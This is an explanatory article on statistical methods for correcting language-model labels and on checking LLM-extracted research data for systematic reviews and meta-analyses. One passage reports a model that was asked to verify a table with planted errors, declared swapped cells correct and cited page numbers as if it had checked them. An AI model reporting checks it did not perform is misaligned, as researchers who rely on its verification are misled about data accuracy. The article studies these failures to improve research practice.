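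The hypotheses are also open to objection. About half of them come from splitting texts into groups automatically, and a word that defines a group can also influence the model's label. If a model tends to label texts containing the word "economy" as right-wing, its errors will differ between texts with and without that word. Card therefore wonders whether the headline figure would hold for hypotheses that researchers care about. But the problem isn't confined to artificial splits, because real groups also differ in vocabulary.

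Eddie Yang and three colleagues found a similar rate when they used 15 models to relabel the data from 14 published political-science papers. According to the summary *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, the new labels changed the original conclusion 37% of the time. Some of the original labels came from older software instead of people, so a changed conclusion isn't always the language model's mistake, but it does show that the result depends on who or what did the labelling.

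### Correcting the result with human labels

A researcher can measure the error in each group and subtract it. The method is to draw a random sample of the texts, have people label them, and calculate

corrected share = mean of the model's labels for all texts + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose people label 500 speeches from each party in the example above, and the errors in the sample match the model's true error rates:

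| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels for all 5,000 speeches | 22% | 26% |
| Speeches in the sample wrongly labelled as opposed | 20 | 40 |
| Opposed speeches in the sample that the model missed | 10 | 10 |
| Mean of human label minus model label | −2 points | −6 points |
| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |

The correction removes the false difference. A real sample wouldn't match the error rates exactly, so the corrected result needs a wider confidence interval. With the model's labels alone, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points and excludes the true value of zero. After correction, it runs from −3.6 to 3.6. With only the 500 human labels per party, it would run from −5.0 to 5.0.

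One can also express the gain as an effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines as the number of human labels that alone would give an equally narrow interval. Here, combining 500 human labels per party with the model's labels gives an effective sample size of about 930.

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions with many variables. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected value,

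*Ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/*π*) × (*Y* − *g*),

where *g* is a prediction of the human label, *Y* is the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and *π* is the text's probability of being in the sample. If people label 10% of the speeches, and a speech in the sample has a prediction of 1 and a human label of 0, its corrected value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. That makes no sense for a single speech, but the text also stands in for nine others that nobody checked, and the average comes out right. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values.

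The method can compute the prediction *g* from the model's label and other variables, using the human sample to estimate how these relate to the human judgement. It splits the texts into parts and predicts the human labels in each part using estimates from the other parts, so that a text's own human label doesn't influence its prediction.

In confidence-driven inference, which Gligorić and colleagues developed, people label more of the texts that the language model is likely to get wrong. The calculation gives each of these texts less weight to offset its higher chance of selection, and also adjusts how much it relies on the model's labels.

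These methods allow for model errors that are large or systematic, but they require every text to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A sample of texts that looked easy to judge would understate the errors, as would one that the researcher had already used to tune the prompt. The sample also has to be large enough for the usual formulas to work. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which intervals based on only 25 human labels contained the true value over 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks, which is good for so few labels but short of the usual 95%.

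The methods also assume that the human labels are correct. If the annotators and the model both read sarcasm literally, the sample shows no error and the correction does not change the result. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) deals with mistakes in the human labels.

### The cost in missed effects

With a wider interval, a study will miss more real effects. Suppose that 20% of the first party's speeches oppose the tax and 24% of the second party's do. A study with perfect labels for all 10,000 speeches would almost certainly detect the difference. It would detect it about 57% of the time with 500 human labels per party and the correction, and about 33% of the time with the human labels alone.

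In this example, the correction works better than human labels alone, but Baumann and colleagues, who compared 21 ways of using a human sample, found the opposite on average. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the hypotheses without a difference came out as significant. Adding the model's labels without a correction raised this to between 30% and 38%. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5%, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it. But these corrections raised the share of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. With 1,000 human labels, using the human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

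The increase of 60 points makes the corrections look worse than they are. Uncorrected labels miss few differences partly because they often produce significant results, whether or not there is a difference. Card argues that the fair comparison is with human labels alone, and is puzzled that the corrections did worse there too, since in theory they should usually do better.

Rare categories may partly explain this. Suppose only 2% of speeches oppose the tax and the model's labels are 94% accurate. Most of its "opposed" labels are wrong, and the difference between human and model labels has almost three times the variance of the human labels. The simple correction is therefore less precise than using the human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with many categories, in one case 48, into separate yes-or-no questions, which must have produced many rare categories. In a sample of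 100 human-labelled texts, a category that makes up 2% of the texts appears about twice, so a more elaborate method has almost no examples of it to learn from.

The usual remedy is to multiply the model's labels by a weight *λ* in both parts of the calculation. Setting *λ* = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting *λ* = 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. But the best weight is hard to estimate when there are few human labels.

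Other evidence suggests that the benefit depends on the data. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* that design-based supervised learning often did better than prediction-powered inference, but its performance varied more across datasets. According to Yang (2025), design-based supervised learning needs 600 to 1,000 or more human labels before it becomes worthwhile. Researchers can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate how many human labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

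### Results with models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of 37 tasks with models from 2026. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026), which used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and an older open-weight model to label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. It measured how far regression coefficients were from those obtained with the full set of human labels, and drew 2,000 different samples of human-labelled texts to see how well each correction works on average. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points for two of the datasets, with 300 human-labelled comments in one and 450 human-labelled protest reports in the other.

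| Data | Model | Model labels alone | Simple correction | Design-based supervised learning | Human sample alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in comments | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Hate speech in comments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Types of protest | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Types of protest | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

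Design-based supervised learning did better than the human sample alone in every row, with fewer human labels than Yang's estimate would require. The simple correction did no better than the human sample, which is consistent with it relying too heavily on the model's labels.

For the protest data, the uncorrected labels gave the estimate closest to the right value. A model's bias can be smaller than the random error from a few hundred human labels, but the researcher can't know this without human labels. The random error shrinks as people label more texts, but labelling more texts with the same model won't remove its bias. The confidence interval from uncorrected labels also doesn't account for the bias, while the 95% intervals from design-based supervised learning contained the right value about 93% to 95% of the time.

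Wang and Li also show that keeping only a single label discards useful information. They asked the models for the probability of each category, then compared using all the probabilities with using only the most likely category from the same answer. Using all the probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 21% with the simple correction and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. Without human labels, it helped in only five of the nine. The probabilities can be informative even if they are inaccurate. For example, when a model gave a higher probability to "factual", more of the five human annotators usually chose that label too.

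### Using several models instead of people

Because human labels are expensive, researchers may have several models vote on each label instead. Voting removes some random mistakes, but Egami and Shin point out that it doesn't justify treating the resulting labels as error-free. If most of the models mistake quotations for the speaker's own opinion, the majority vote will mislabel the same speeches.

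Egami and Shin propose a correction that needs at least three models and no human labels. If the models make mistakes independently, their pattern of agreement reveals how often each one is wrong, and the method uses those error rates to correct the regression. Because some texts are hard for every model, the method assumes only that mistakes are independent among texts with similar measured features, such as length, style or content. With more than three models, researchers can partly test this assumption.

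The method can't correct a mistake that the models share for reasons those features don't capture. Such mistakes occur in other kinds of extraction. In PlotGround, for example, half of the models misread the same bar in the same way. A random sample of human labels would reveal a shared error, unless the human labellers make it too.

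## Checks on extracted data and what passes them

The table lists seven checks researchers can run on extracted data before analysing it, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, with the errors each can catch.

| Check | Omissions | Fabricated values | Misattributed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Only in compulsory fields | Only if the type is wrong | Only if the type is wrong |
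| Range and consistency rules | Few | Implausible ones | Those that clash with other fields |
| Quotation from the source, matched by software | None | Most | Few |
| Same model rereads the source | Some | Some | Some |
| Second model extracts the same data | If only one model makes the error | If only one model makes the error | If only one model makes the error |
| Person checks every field | If the person searches for missing values | Nearly all | If the person reads the context |
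| Person audits a random sample | Those in the sample | Those in the sample | Those in the sample |

An audit corrects few errors, but it is the only one of these checks that estimates how many remain.

### Format, range and consistency

A format check compares the output with the schema, not with the document. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, had a language model classify 14,767 papers that introduce AI benchmarks by seven fields, such as subject area and scoring method. All seven fields passed the format check for 14,736 papers, or 99.8%. Wang notes that passing doesn't show the labels are correct. A later check of 100 random papers confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection but didn't cover the seven fields, so it gives no error rate for them.

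Range rules reject impossible values. In an example from *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026), a model extracts the date 31 February 2024 and the amount $1,530.50 from a payment notice. A rule can reject the date because no such day exists. The amount is also wrong, since the notice lists $1,530.00, but a range rule would accept it because it is plausible.

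Consistency rules compare fields and can catch some misattributed values. Suppose the report on the knee trial also gives a *p* value of 0.04 for the difference at 12 weeks. Software can recalculate this from the six numbers in the record. It gets 0.04 from the correct numbers, 0.32 if the exercise group's mean is the week-24 value of 38.0, and less than 0.01 if a standard error of 2.45 replaces that group's standard deviation. The software would flag either mismatch. But if the model takes all six numbers and the *p* value from week 24, they agree with one another and the record passes.

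In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) list several mistakes that could produce such a record in their pipeline for systematic reviews. The model may use the wrong table, pick the wrong primary outcome, or confuse results for everyone assigned to a treatment with results for only those who followed it. Each can yield a complete and consistent set of numbers.

Rules work best when a mistake breaks the structure of the data. In *Schemas That Hold* (2026), a language model proposed how to arrange scientific tables in a database, and software checked each proposal before creating anything. Ten of the 25 first proposals failed at least one check. One contained a mistake about subject IDs, and the software also rejected the model's first attempt to fix it. The paper reports that the checks caught every failure, which is true almost by definition because a proposal counts as a failure only if a rule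 can detect the problem.

### Requiring a quotation

A pipeline can require the model to support each value with a quotation. Software then searches the document for the quotation, and the quotation for the value. Here is how four entries from the knee trial would fare:

| Entry | Quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age 61 (fabricated) | None exists | Rejected |
| Exercise mean at 12 weeks 38.0 (misattributed) | "At 24 weeks the means were 38.0 and 42.3" | Accepted |
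| Usual-care SD left blank (omission) | None required | Accepted |
| Exercise SD 18.5, calculated from a reported standard error of 2.45 (correct) | The sentence containing 2.45 | Rejected |

If the model invents a sentence to support the fabricated age, the search doesn't find it. (An invented age could still pass if the report happened to mention 61 of something else and the software checked only for the number.)

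The misattributed mean passes because the quotation is genuine. A person who read it would notice the words "24 weeks", so quotations help human verifiers. But the model might quote only "the means were 38.0 and 42.3", or a table row without its headings, and then even a careful reader would have to go back to the report.

Omissions pass checks because no sentence in a report can prove that the report lacks something. A pipeline could require the model to list the sections it searched, but the list wouldn't show that the model read them properly.

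The last row is a false alarm. To avoid it, the pipeline has to store the reported number and the calculation along with the result. PDF conversion also causes false alarms, because a ligature or a stray line break can prevent a correct quotation from matching exactly. Researchers may respond by accepting approximate matches, which lets through more wrong quotations.

The quotation check therefore works best against fabrication, which may be the least common kind of error. Most errors in the outcome data that Oami and colleagues examined were missing or incorrect values, and fabricated values were rarer. In Xie and colleagues' test, most of MetaRigor's wrong results had valid links to the source, and much of the padding that Barali and Paudel found in lists came from the document itself.

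### Asking a model to find the errors

A language model can reread the document, so in principle it can find all three kinds of error. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ten documents used came from a scoping review, which maps the literature on a broad topic, here health objectives in urban and regional planning. A person had already extracted the data, mostly by copying passages word for word.

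The model first reviewed the original table and judged it accurate, with room for minor improvements. It proposed 15 corrections to citation details, four of them potentially useful, and 38 additional passages, eight of them potentially useful. Four of its suggested passages came from the wrong document or from the table it was checking.

The researchers then planted errors in the table and told the model to compare it carefully with the documents.

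| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date for each of the ten documents | 1 of 10 |
| Same type of policy objective for every document, wrong for seven | 0 of 7 |
| Two columns swapped and rows swapped, affecting 40 cells | None |
| Random passages inserted | 1 of 4 |

The model detected 2 of 39 errors (5%), a total that doesn't count each of the 40 swapped cells separately. It reported that the swapped cells were correct and cited page numbers as the source. It also cited pages for two of the random passages.

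A simple text search of each document for the passages attributed to it would have caught the swapped rows, because their passages came from a different document. The swapped columns would have passed, because their passages came from the right document and were only under the wrong heading.

The test was hard in that the model had to check five documents from a single prompt, and much of the data was open-ended text. Newer models working on one document at a time would probably find more errors. Still, a page number in a model's feedback doesn't prove that the model compared the entry with the page. Researchers who rely on such feedback can test it by planting a few errors.

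A model that checks its own extraction may repeat its original misreading, as models have done when reading the same chart more than once. Similarly, Lin and Yeh point out that when one model selects studies for a review twice, agreement between the runs measures how stable its decisions are, not how good they are. A second look improved the outcome data from one model in Oami and colleagues' test, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Kataoka and colleagues' insomnia trials.

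### What confidence scores can rank

A model can score each extracted value, rather than declare it right or wrong, so that reviewers know where to look first. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which offers a scoring method called CONSTRUCT. The method sends the document and the extracted data to a language model five times, with different instructions. Some ask for a score for the whole output, some for a score for each field, and some for a list of fields that look wrong. It then averages the answers.

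It calculates part of the overall score as the harmonic mean of the field scores, which stays low if any field is low. In the payment example, the scores are 0.99 for the vendor, 0.03 for the date, 0.16 for the amount and 0.98 for the currency. Their ordinary average is 0.54, but their harmonic mean is about 0.10, which is a better warning that something in the record is wrong.

In tests on output from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, CONSTRUCT's scores distinguished correct outputs from wrong ones better than simpler methods did. The tests used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one. This measure depends only on how the scores rank the outputs. If every correct output scored 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, but someone who read 0.95 as a 5% chance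 of error would be misled, because every output with that score would be wrong.

One of the simpler methods uses the probability the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote it. Its results varied widely between models, and these probabilities aren't available for some models. Because they measure how expected the text is, a number copied faithfully from the wrong column may still get a high probability.

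Even a perfect ranking may save less review work than expected. Goh and Mueller describe companies where people review only the 1% to 5% of cases with the lowest scores. In their test on extracting personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the documents entirely right. Reviewing the worst 5% of documents would still leave errors in at least 49% of all documents. Ranking individual fields is more promising because only 2.1% of them were wrong, and an ideal ranking would put all of those at the bottom.

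Lin and Yeh describe the confidence scores in their pipeline as uncalibrated and use them only to decide what to review first. To estimate error rates from the scores, researchers would have to check a random sample of fields in each score range, including the highest.

### When two models agree

If two models extract the same data independently, a person can limit their checking to the fields where the models differ. This copies the usual arrangement with two human readers. Its value depends on how often both models make the same mistake.

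Suppose each of two models gets 500 of 10,000 fields wrong, or 5%. If their errors are independent, the second model also gets 5% of the first model's 500 wrong fields wrong, so both are wrong on 25. Comparing the two outputs would reveal any of these where the wrong values differ, so at most 25 errors pass unnoticed. If the second model is instead wrong on 30% of those 500 fields, up to 150 errors pass.

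| Share of one model's errors that recur in the other | Fields where the models disagree | Fields where they agree | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 950 | 9,050 | 25 |
| 30% | 700 | 9,300 | 150 |
| 60% | 400 | 9,600 | 300 |

The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong value. As they share more errors, concordance rises from 90.5% to 96%, leaving fewer values for a person to check, and the number of errors that pass grows twelvefold.

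The 60% in the last row is realistic for at least one test. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Of the 384 fields, GPT-5.2 got 25 wrong and Gemini got 21 wrong. Both were wrong in 15, which is 60% of GPT-5.2's errors. If the errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong in only one or two fields.

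Both models were only partly right in another 28 fields, for example because they gave a count without its percentage. At least one model was not fully correct in 69 fields, and in 43 of those both models were wrong to the same degree. The paper's abstract reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of the fields, but the counts in its table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%.

The overlap could be smaller than it looks, because Vivekanantha and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 pairs of wrong answers were identical. Some answers may also have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the reference standard, which two medical students produced and a surgical trainee checked. The same trainee then graded the models' answers. When two models agree with each other but not with the reference, the source is worth rereading to check which is wrong.

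An earlier test used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract data from 17 publications on prostate cancer trials. The models agreed on 342 of 391 answers, and 94% of those were correct, so they agreed on about 20 wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about four. Nearly all the shared errors were omissions, since almost every value the models agreed on was correct.

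The researchers then showed each model the other's answer for the 49 disagreements and asked it to reconsider. The models came to agree on 25 of them, but only 76% of these new agreements were correct. This left fewer disagreements for a person to review, but about six wrong answers that a reviewer might have caught were no longer flagged.

Shared errors occur partly because some fields are hard for any reader. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, which tested an AI platform on a review of pneumococcal vaccination, human reviewers had disagreed with each other on 61% of the items the platform got wrong. Using models from different companies can reduce errors specific to one model, but an ambiguous table can still mislead all of them.

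### How well people check

A person with the source document can catch every kind of error, but may not look closely enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. People sometimes follow wrong advice, and they also miss problems the system didn't point out. Explanations can make this worse, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. It also helps if people decide for themselves before seeing the system's answer.

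These findings suggest that a quotation helps a verifier check a completed field but not a blank one. With a highlighted sentence, the verifier can check a completed field in a few seconds instead of searching through 20 pages. A blank field has no sentence to highlight, so the verifier has to do almost the same work as the original extractor.

*FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on extracting procedures from maintenance flowcharts, reaches a different conclusion from research on automation bias. It argues that people notice missing information more easily than wrong entries, so an extraction system should favour precision over recall and leave out doubtful items. This may be good advice for flowcharts, where a missing box is obvious beside the original drawing. It is riskier for trial reports, because omissions were the most common error in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial even after a human check.

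People also judge data by how normal it looks. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) gave 51 participants small tables based on the Canadian census. The participants often flagged valid records with unusual combinations of attributes, and they became more suspicious of a correct entry if its format was odd, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals. Technical experience didn't remove these tendencies. Someone who judges data this way will question a genuine outlier but accept a misattributed mean of 38.0 because it looks normal.

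In another task, participants chose an education level for a 35-year-old teacher whose record lacked one. A program then suggested "high school", and participants showed only limited willingness to switch to it. This is encouraging, but the suggestion was obviously odd and participants had already chosen an answer, whereas a verifier usually sees a plausible value before forming an opinion. Participants also had no source document to consult, so the study measured how well they judged plausibility rather than how well they checked a value against a text.

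Human checks on human work give some idea of what verification can achieve. In *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure*, one researcher extracted 31 variables from each of 188 reviews and others verified them. The researchers had to discuss at least one variable in 45 of the reviews, so the verifiers were not approving everything. Many disagreements were about judgement calls, such as whether a review had adequately shown that it followed a reporting checklist.

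Two people working independently also leave errors. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained people read every article to create the reference standard, and an expert settled their disagreements. The researchers still corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, mostly because people had disagreed about what counts as data sharing. A clearer definition would have prevented more of these errors than adding a third reader.

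Checking every field thoroughly takes much of the time that the model saved. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* therefore recommends concentrating on the steps where errors matter most. It discusses Quicker, a clinical guideline drafting system whose numerical extraction had a precision of only about 72%, and proposes that people verify the primary outcomes and main effect estimates of the most influential trials. A reviewer could also extract these few numbers independently, before looking at the model's values.

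### Auditing a random sample

After the other checks, some errors will remain. To estimate how many, a researcher can draw fields at random and compare each with its source. If a share *p* of the fields is wrong, a sample of *n* independent fields contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

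If a researcher checks 100 fields and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, so a table of 10,000 fields could still contain about 300 errors. To lower the limit to 1%, the researcher would have to check about 300 fields and find no errors.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster within a document. Suppose the 100 fields include ten from each of ten reports. If the fields from a report tend to be all correct or all wrong, the sample is closer to ten observations than to 100, and the limit rises to 26%. Drawing one field from each of 100 reports avoids this, though opening 100 reports takes longer.

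The sample also has to include blank fields, or it won't reveal omissions. It makes sense to sample the outcomes separately from easy fields such as the journal and year.

*Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* sets out a complete audit rule. The project aims to agree on which outcomes trials of treatments for viral respiratory infections should measure, and an AI tool will extract data from earlier studies. Two people will check at least 200 random items, or 10% of all items if that is more. They will accept the extraction if the discrepancy rate is at most 5% and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is at most 8%. Otherwise they will enlarge the sample and, if necessary, change the model or its instructions. If the rate still exceeds 5% at the end, people will review everything that remains.

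With 200 items, the usual formula for the interval allows at most nine discrepancies. A tool with a true error rate of 8% would pass the first audit only about 4% of the time. The rule is stricter than its designers seem to have intended. They estimated that a tool with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 80% of the time, but with 200 items it would pass only about 45% of the time.

The rule weights all items equally, including authors, journal and country, so a tool could pass with many errors in the outcomes and time points. With labelled texts, researchers can also use a random sample to correct the final estimate statistically.

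### What review organisations require

Four organisations that publish systematic reviews adopted a common position on AI in 2025: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result and have to keep AI under human oversight.

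Authors must also disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and the statement explicitly includes extracting numbers. They should report the tool's name and version, the date and purpose of use, its limitations, and any financial or other interest they have in it. They should justify their choice with evidence that the tool works in a review like theirs, and describe how they verified its output. The organisations recommend publishing prompts and outputs where possible, which would allow others to repeat the checks.

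The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), guidance for reviewers, tool developers and publishers. More than 30 authors from review organisations around the world contributed to it, according to a presentation published by the US National Academies. The third of the three RAISE papers covers how to select and use tools.

That third paper currently recommends using tools based on language models only with safeguards. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, explains that reviewers must either have people verify the output or test the tool within their own review, but don't have to do both. A team could therefore validate a tool on a sample and accept the remaining output unchecked, which would make the size and design of the sample crucial.

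Neither document sets a maximum error rate. Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on what is good enough and advises reviewers to set their thresholds before testing. Cochrane has done so for its CESAR project, which will compare AI tools with conventional methods in about 15 review updates. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) explains that CESAR is modelled on drug trials in which several treatments share one control group. Researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study.

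CESAR will stop using an extraction tool if its estimated recall is below 92% or if more than 3% of its entries contain major errors. It will also stop if the confidence interval shows that the tool is unlikely to reach the stricter targets of 97% recall and 2% major errors. In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, people working without AI had a recall of only 86.5%, which would be below the 92% limit if CESAR measures recall in the same way.

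The requirement to cite evidence for a tool is only as good as the published evaluations. In June 2026, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks, including screening and data extraction. For 99.8% of the tasks, the studies didn't report locking the test set before the researchers refined their prompts. Locking means setting the test documents aside so that nobody can tune the prompt to those particular documents.

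Some researchers may have locked their test sets without mentioning it. The studies also scored poorly on reporting which model and settings they used, averaging 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. For nearly half of the tasks, the researchers suggested that the model was ready for practical use, though almost always with reservations. A review team that cites one of these evaluations can rarely tell whether the reported accuracy would hold for documents the researchers hadn't used to improve the prompt.

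## What extraction errors do to a meta-analysis

An error rate alone isn't enough to judge how far off a meta-analysis will be, because some wrong values barely change the pooled result and others determine it. Most meta-analyses calculate a weighted average of the trials' results. In the common inverse-variance method, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe in Cochrane's handbook chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, the calculation is

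pooled effect = Σ*wᵢyᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = 1/SE*ᵢ*²,

where *yᵢ* is the effect in trial *i* and SE*ᵢ* is its standard error. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1/√(Σ*wᵢ*). Large trials have small standard errors, so they count for more. A trial also counts for more if someone has entered too small a standard deviation for it.

### A standard error recorded as a standard deviation

Suppose five trials each have 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 10, and the mean differences between the groups are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4. Each difference has a standard error of 1.41 and a weight of 0.5. The pooled difference is 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.8.

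Suppose the fifth report gives standard errors instead of standard deviations, and the extractor copies them into the standard deviation field. The standard error of each group's mean is 10/√100, so the table contains a 1 where it should contain a 10. The trial's weight rises from 0.5 to 50, and the pooled difference becomes 3.9, with an interval from 3.6 to 4.2, even though all five mean differences are still correct.

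This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, which takes the weights as they are. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect varies between trials, estimates the variance of those true effects (τ²), and adds it to each trial's own variance:

*wᵢ* = 1/(SE*ᵢ*² + τ²).

With the correct data, τ² is zero and the two models give the same result. The error makes the fifth trial seem to contradict the others, which raises τ² to about 2.1. The fifth trial then gets about twice the weight of each other trial, not 100 times.

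| Data and model | Fifth trial's share of the weight | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data, either model | 20% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Error in the fifth trial, fixed effect | 96% | 3.9 | 3.6 to 4.2 |
| Error in the fifth trial, random effects | 33% | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.6 |

The random-effects figures use the default methods in RevMan, Cochrane's software. Deeks and colleagues warn that the default interval can be too narrow when there are few trials. The alternative they describe would give an interval from just above zero to 3.9.

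A random-effects model offers much less protection when the analysis uses standardised mean differences, because the standard deviation is then part of the effect. In the example, the error changes the fifth trial's standardised difference from 0.4 to 4.0. The correct pooled value is 0.16, but with the error a fixed-effect analysis gives 0.40 and a random-effects analysis gives 0.87. The random-effects estimate is worse because that model weights all five trials almost equally. The fixed-effect analysis gives the fifth trial only 8% of the weight, because the variance of a standardised difference grows with its size.

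Cochrane calls mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation "particularly misleading" and notes that trial reports themselves sometimes confuse the two. The mistake is also common. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius, 2022) examined 20 highly cited meta-analyses on strength and conditioning and found the mistake in nine. The true number may be higher, since five of the 20 didn't report individual effect sizes and the researchers checked only the largest effects in the rest. In one case, an average improvement of 25 kg in the squat became an effect of 14.1 standard deviations instead of 3.1, because someone had divided by the standard error (1.7) rather than the standard deviation (7.7).

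Most of these errors are harder to spot on a plot than an effect of 14. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, rechecked a random-effects meta-analysis of whether recreational football improves adults' aerobic fitness. Nine of its 16 effect sizes had been calculated with standard errors instead of standard deviations. Correcting them lowered the pooled standardised difference from 1.46 to 0.54. Only three of the 16 effects were around 3 or higher, the level at which Kadlec and colleagues advise suspicion. The median sample size was 15, and in a group of that size the mix-up multiplies an effect by about 3.9, so a true effect of 0.4 would become 1.5, which is large but believable.

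The same meta-analysis also found that football improved fitness more than running did. Sandercock's abstract reads as if correcting the standard errors made this difference non-significant. In the full results, the correction reduced the difference from 0.68 to 0.29, which was still significant. The difference became non-significant only when Sandercock also removed two studies that appeared to be duplicates.

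These were all human errors, and every report that gave standard errors had labelled them clearly. How often language models make the same mistake is unknown.

### Errors a forest plot doesn't show

Reviewers usually look at their results in a forest plot. It shows each trial's effect as a block, with a horizontal line for the confidence interval, and the pooled effect as a diamond at the bottom. In the five-trial example, the fifth trial would have an enormous block on a very short line, but other errors leave the plot looking normal.

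Xie and colleagues found an extraction error when they ran MetaRigor and three other systems on seven published reviews, from data extraction to the finished manuscript. One review covered thrombectomy for large strokes, the removal of a clot from a brain artery. It included the SELECT2 trial, whose report gives deaths both in hospital and within 90 days. The review needed the 90-day figure, but OpenHands CLI entered the hospital deaths. The risks, ratios and weights below follow from the two sets of counts.

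| | Deaths in hospital (entered) | Deaths within 90 days (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 68 of 177 (38.4%) |
| Medical treatment only | 44 of 174 (25.3%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| Risk ratio | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 95% interval | 0.65 to 1.35 | 0.72 to 1.20 |
| Fewer deaths per 1,000 patients | 17 | 31 |
| Fixed-effect weight | 28 | 58 |

The error would barely move the study's block on the forest plot. The block would be smaller and its confidence interval wider, but nobody would find that odd without knowing the right numbers.

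The error still matters because the trial loses half its weight in a fixed-effect analysis, which moves the pooled risk ratio towards those of the other trials. The absolute risks are also much too low. A doctor who relied on the entry would tell patients that about 24% of those treated die within 90 days, when 38% did in the trial. Reviewers often convert a pooled risk ratio into absolute numbers, and Deeks and colleagues point out that this requires an assumed risk for the comparison group. Reviewers who took that risk from this entry would understate the number of deaths that treatment prevents.

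The later steps did not reveal the error. OpenHands CLI rated its incorrect result as having a high risk of bias, but MetaRigor gave the correct result the same rating. OpenHands CLI's final table still listed the hospital deaths as deaths within 90 days.

In the same review, Meta-pipe also recorded a wrong number for the trial RESCUE-Japan LIMIT. It recorded that 58 patients in the thrombectomy group had died or needed constant care at 90 days, when the correct number was 36. The wrong number went into the statistics and the material for the manuscript. If the other three numbers in the record were right, this error would make the trial's risk ratio 61% too high, and any true ratio between 0.62 and 1 would appear as harm instead of benefit.

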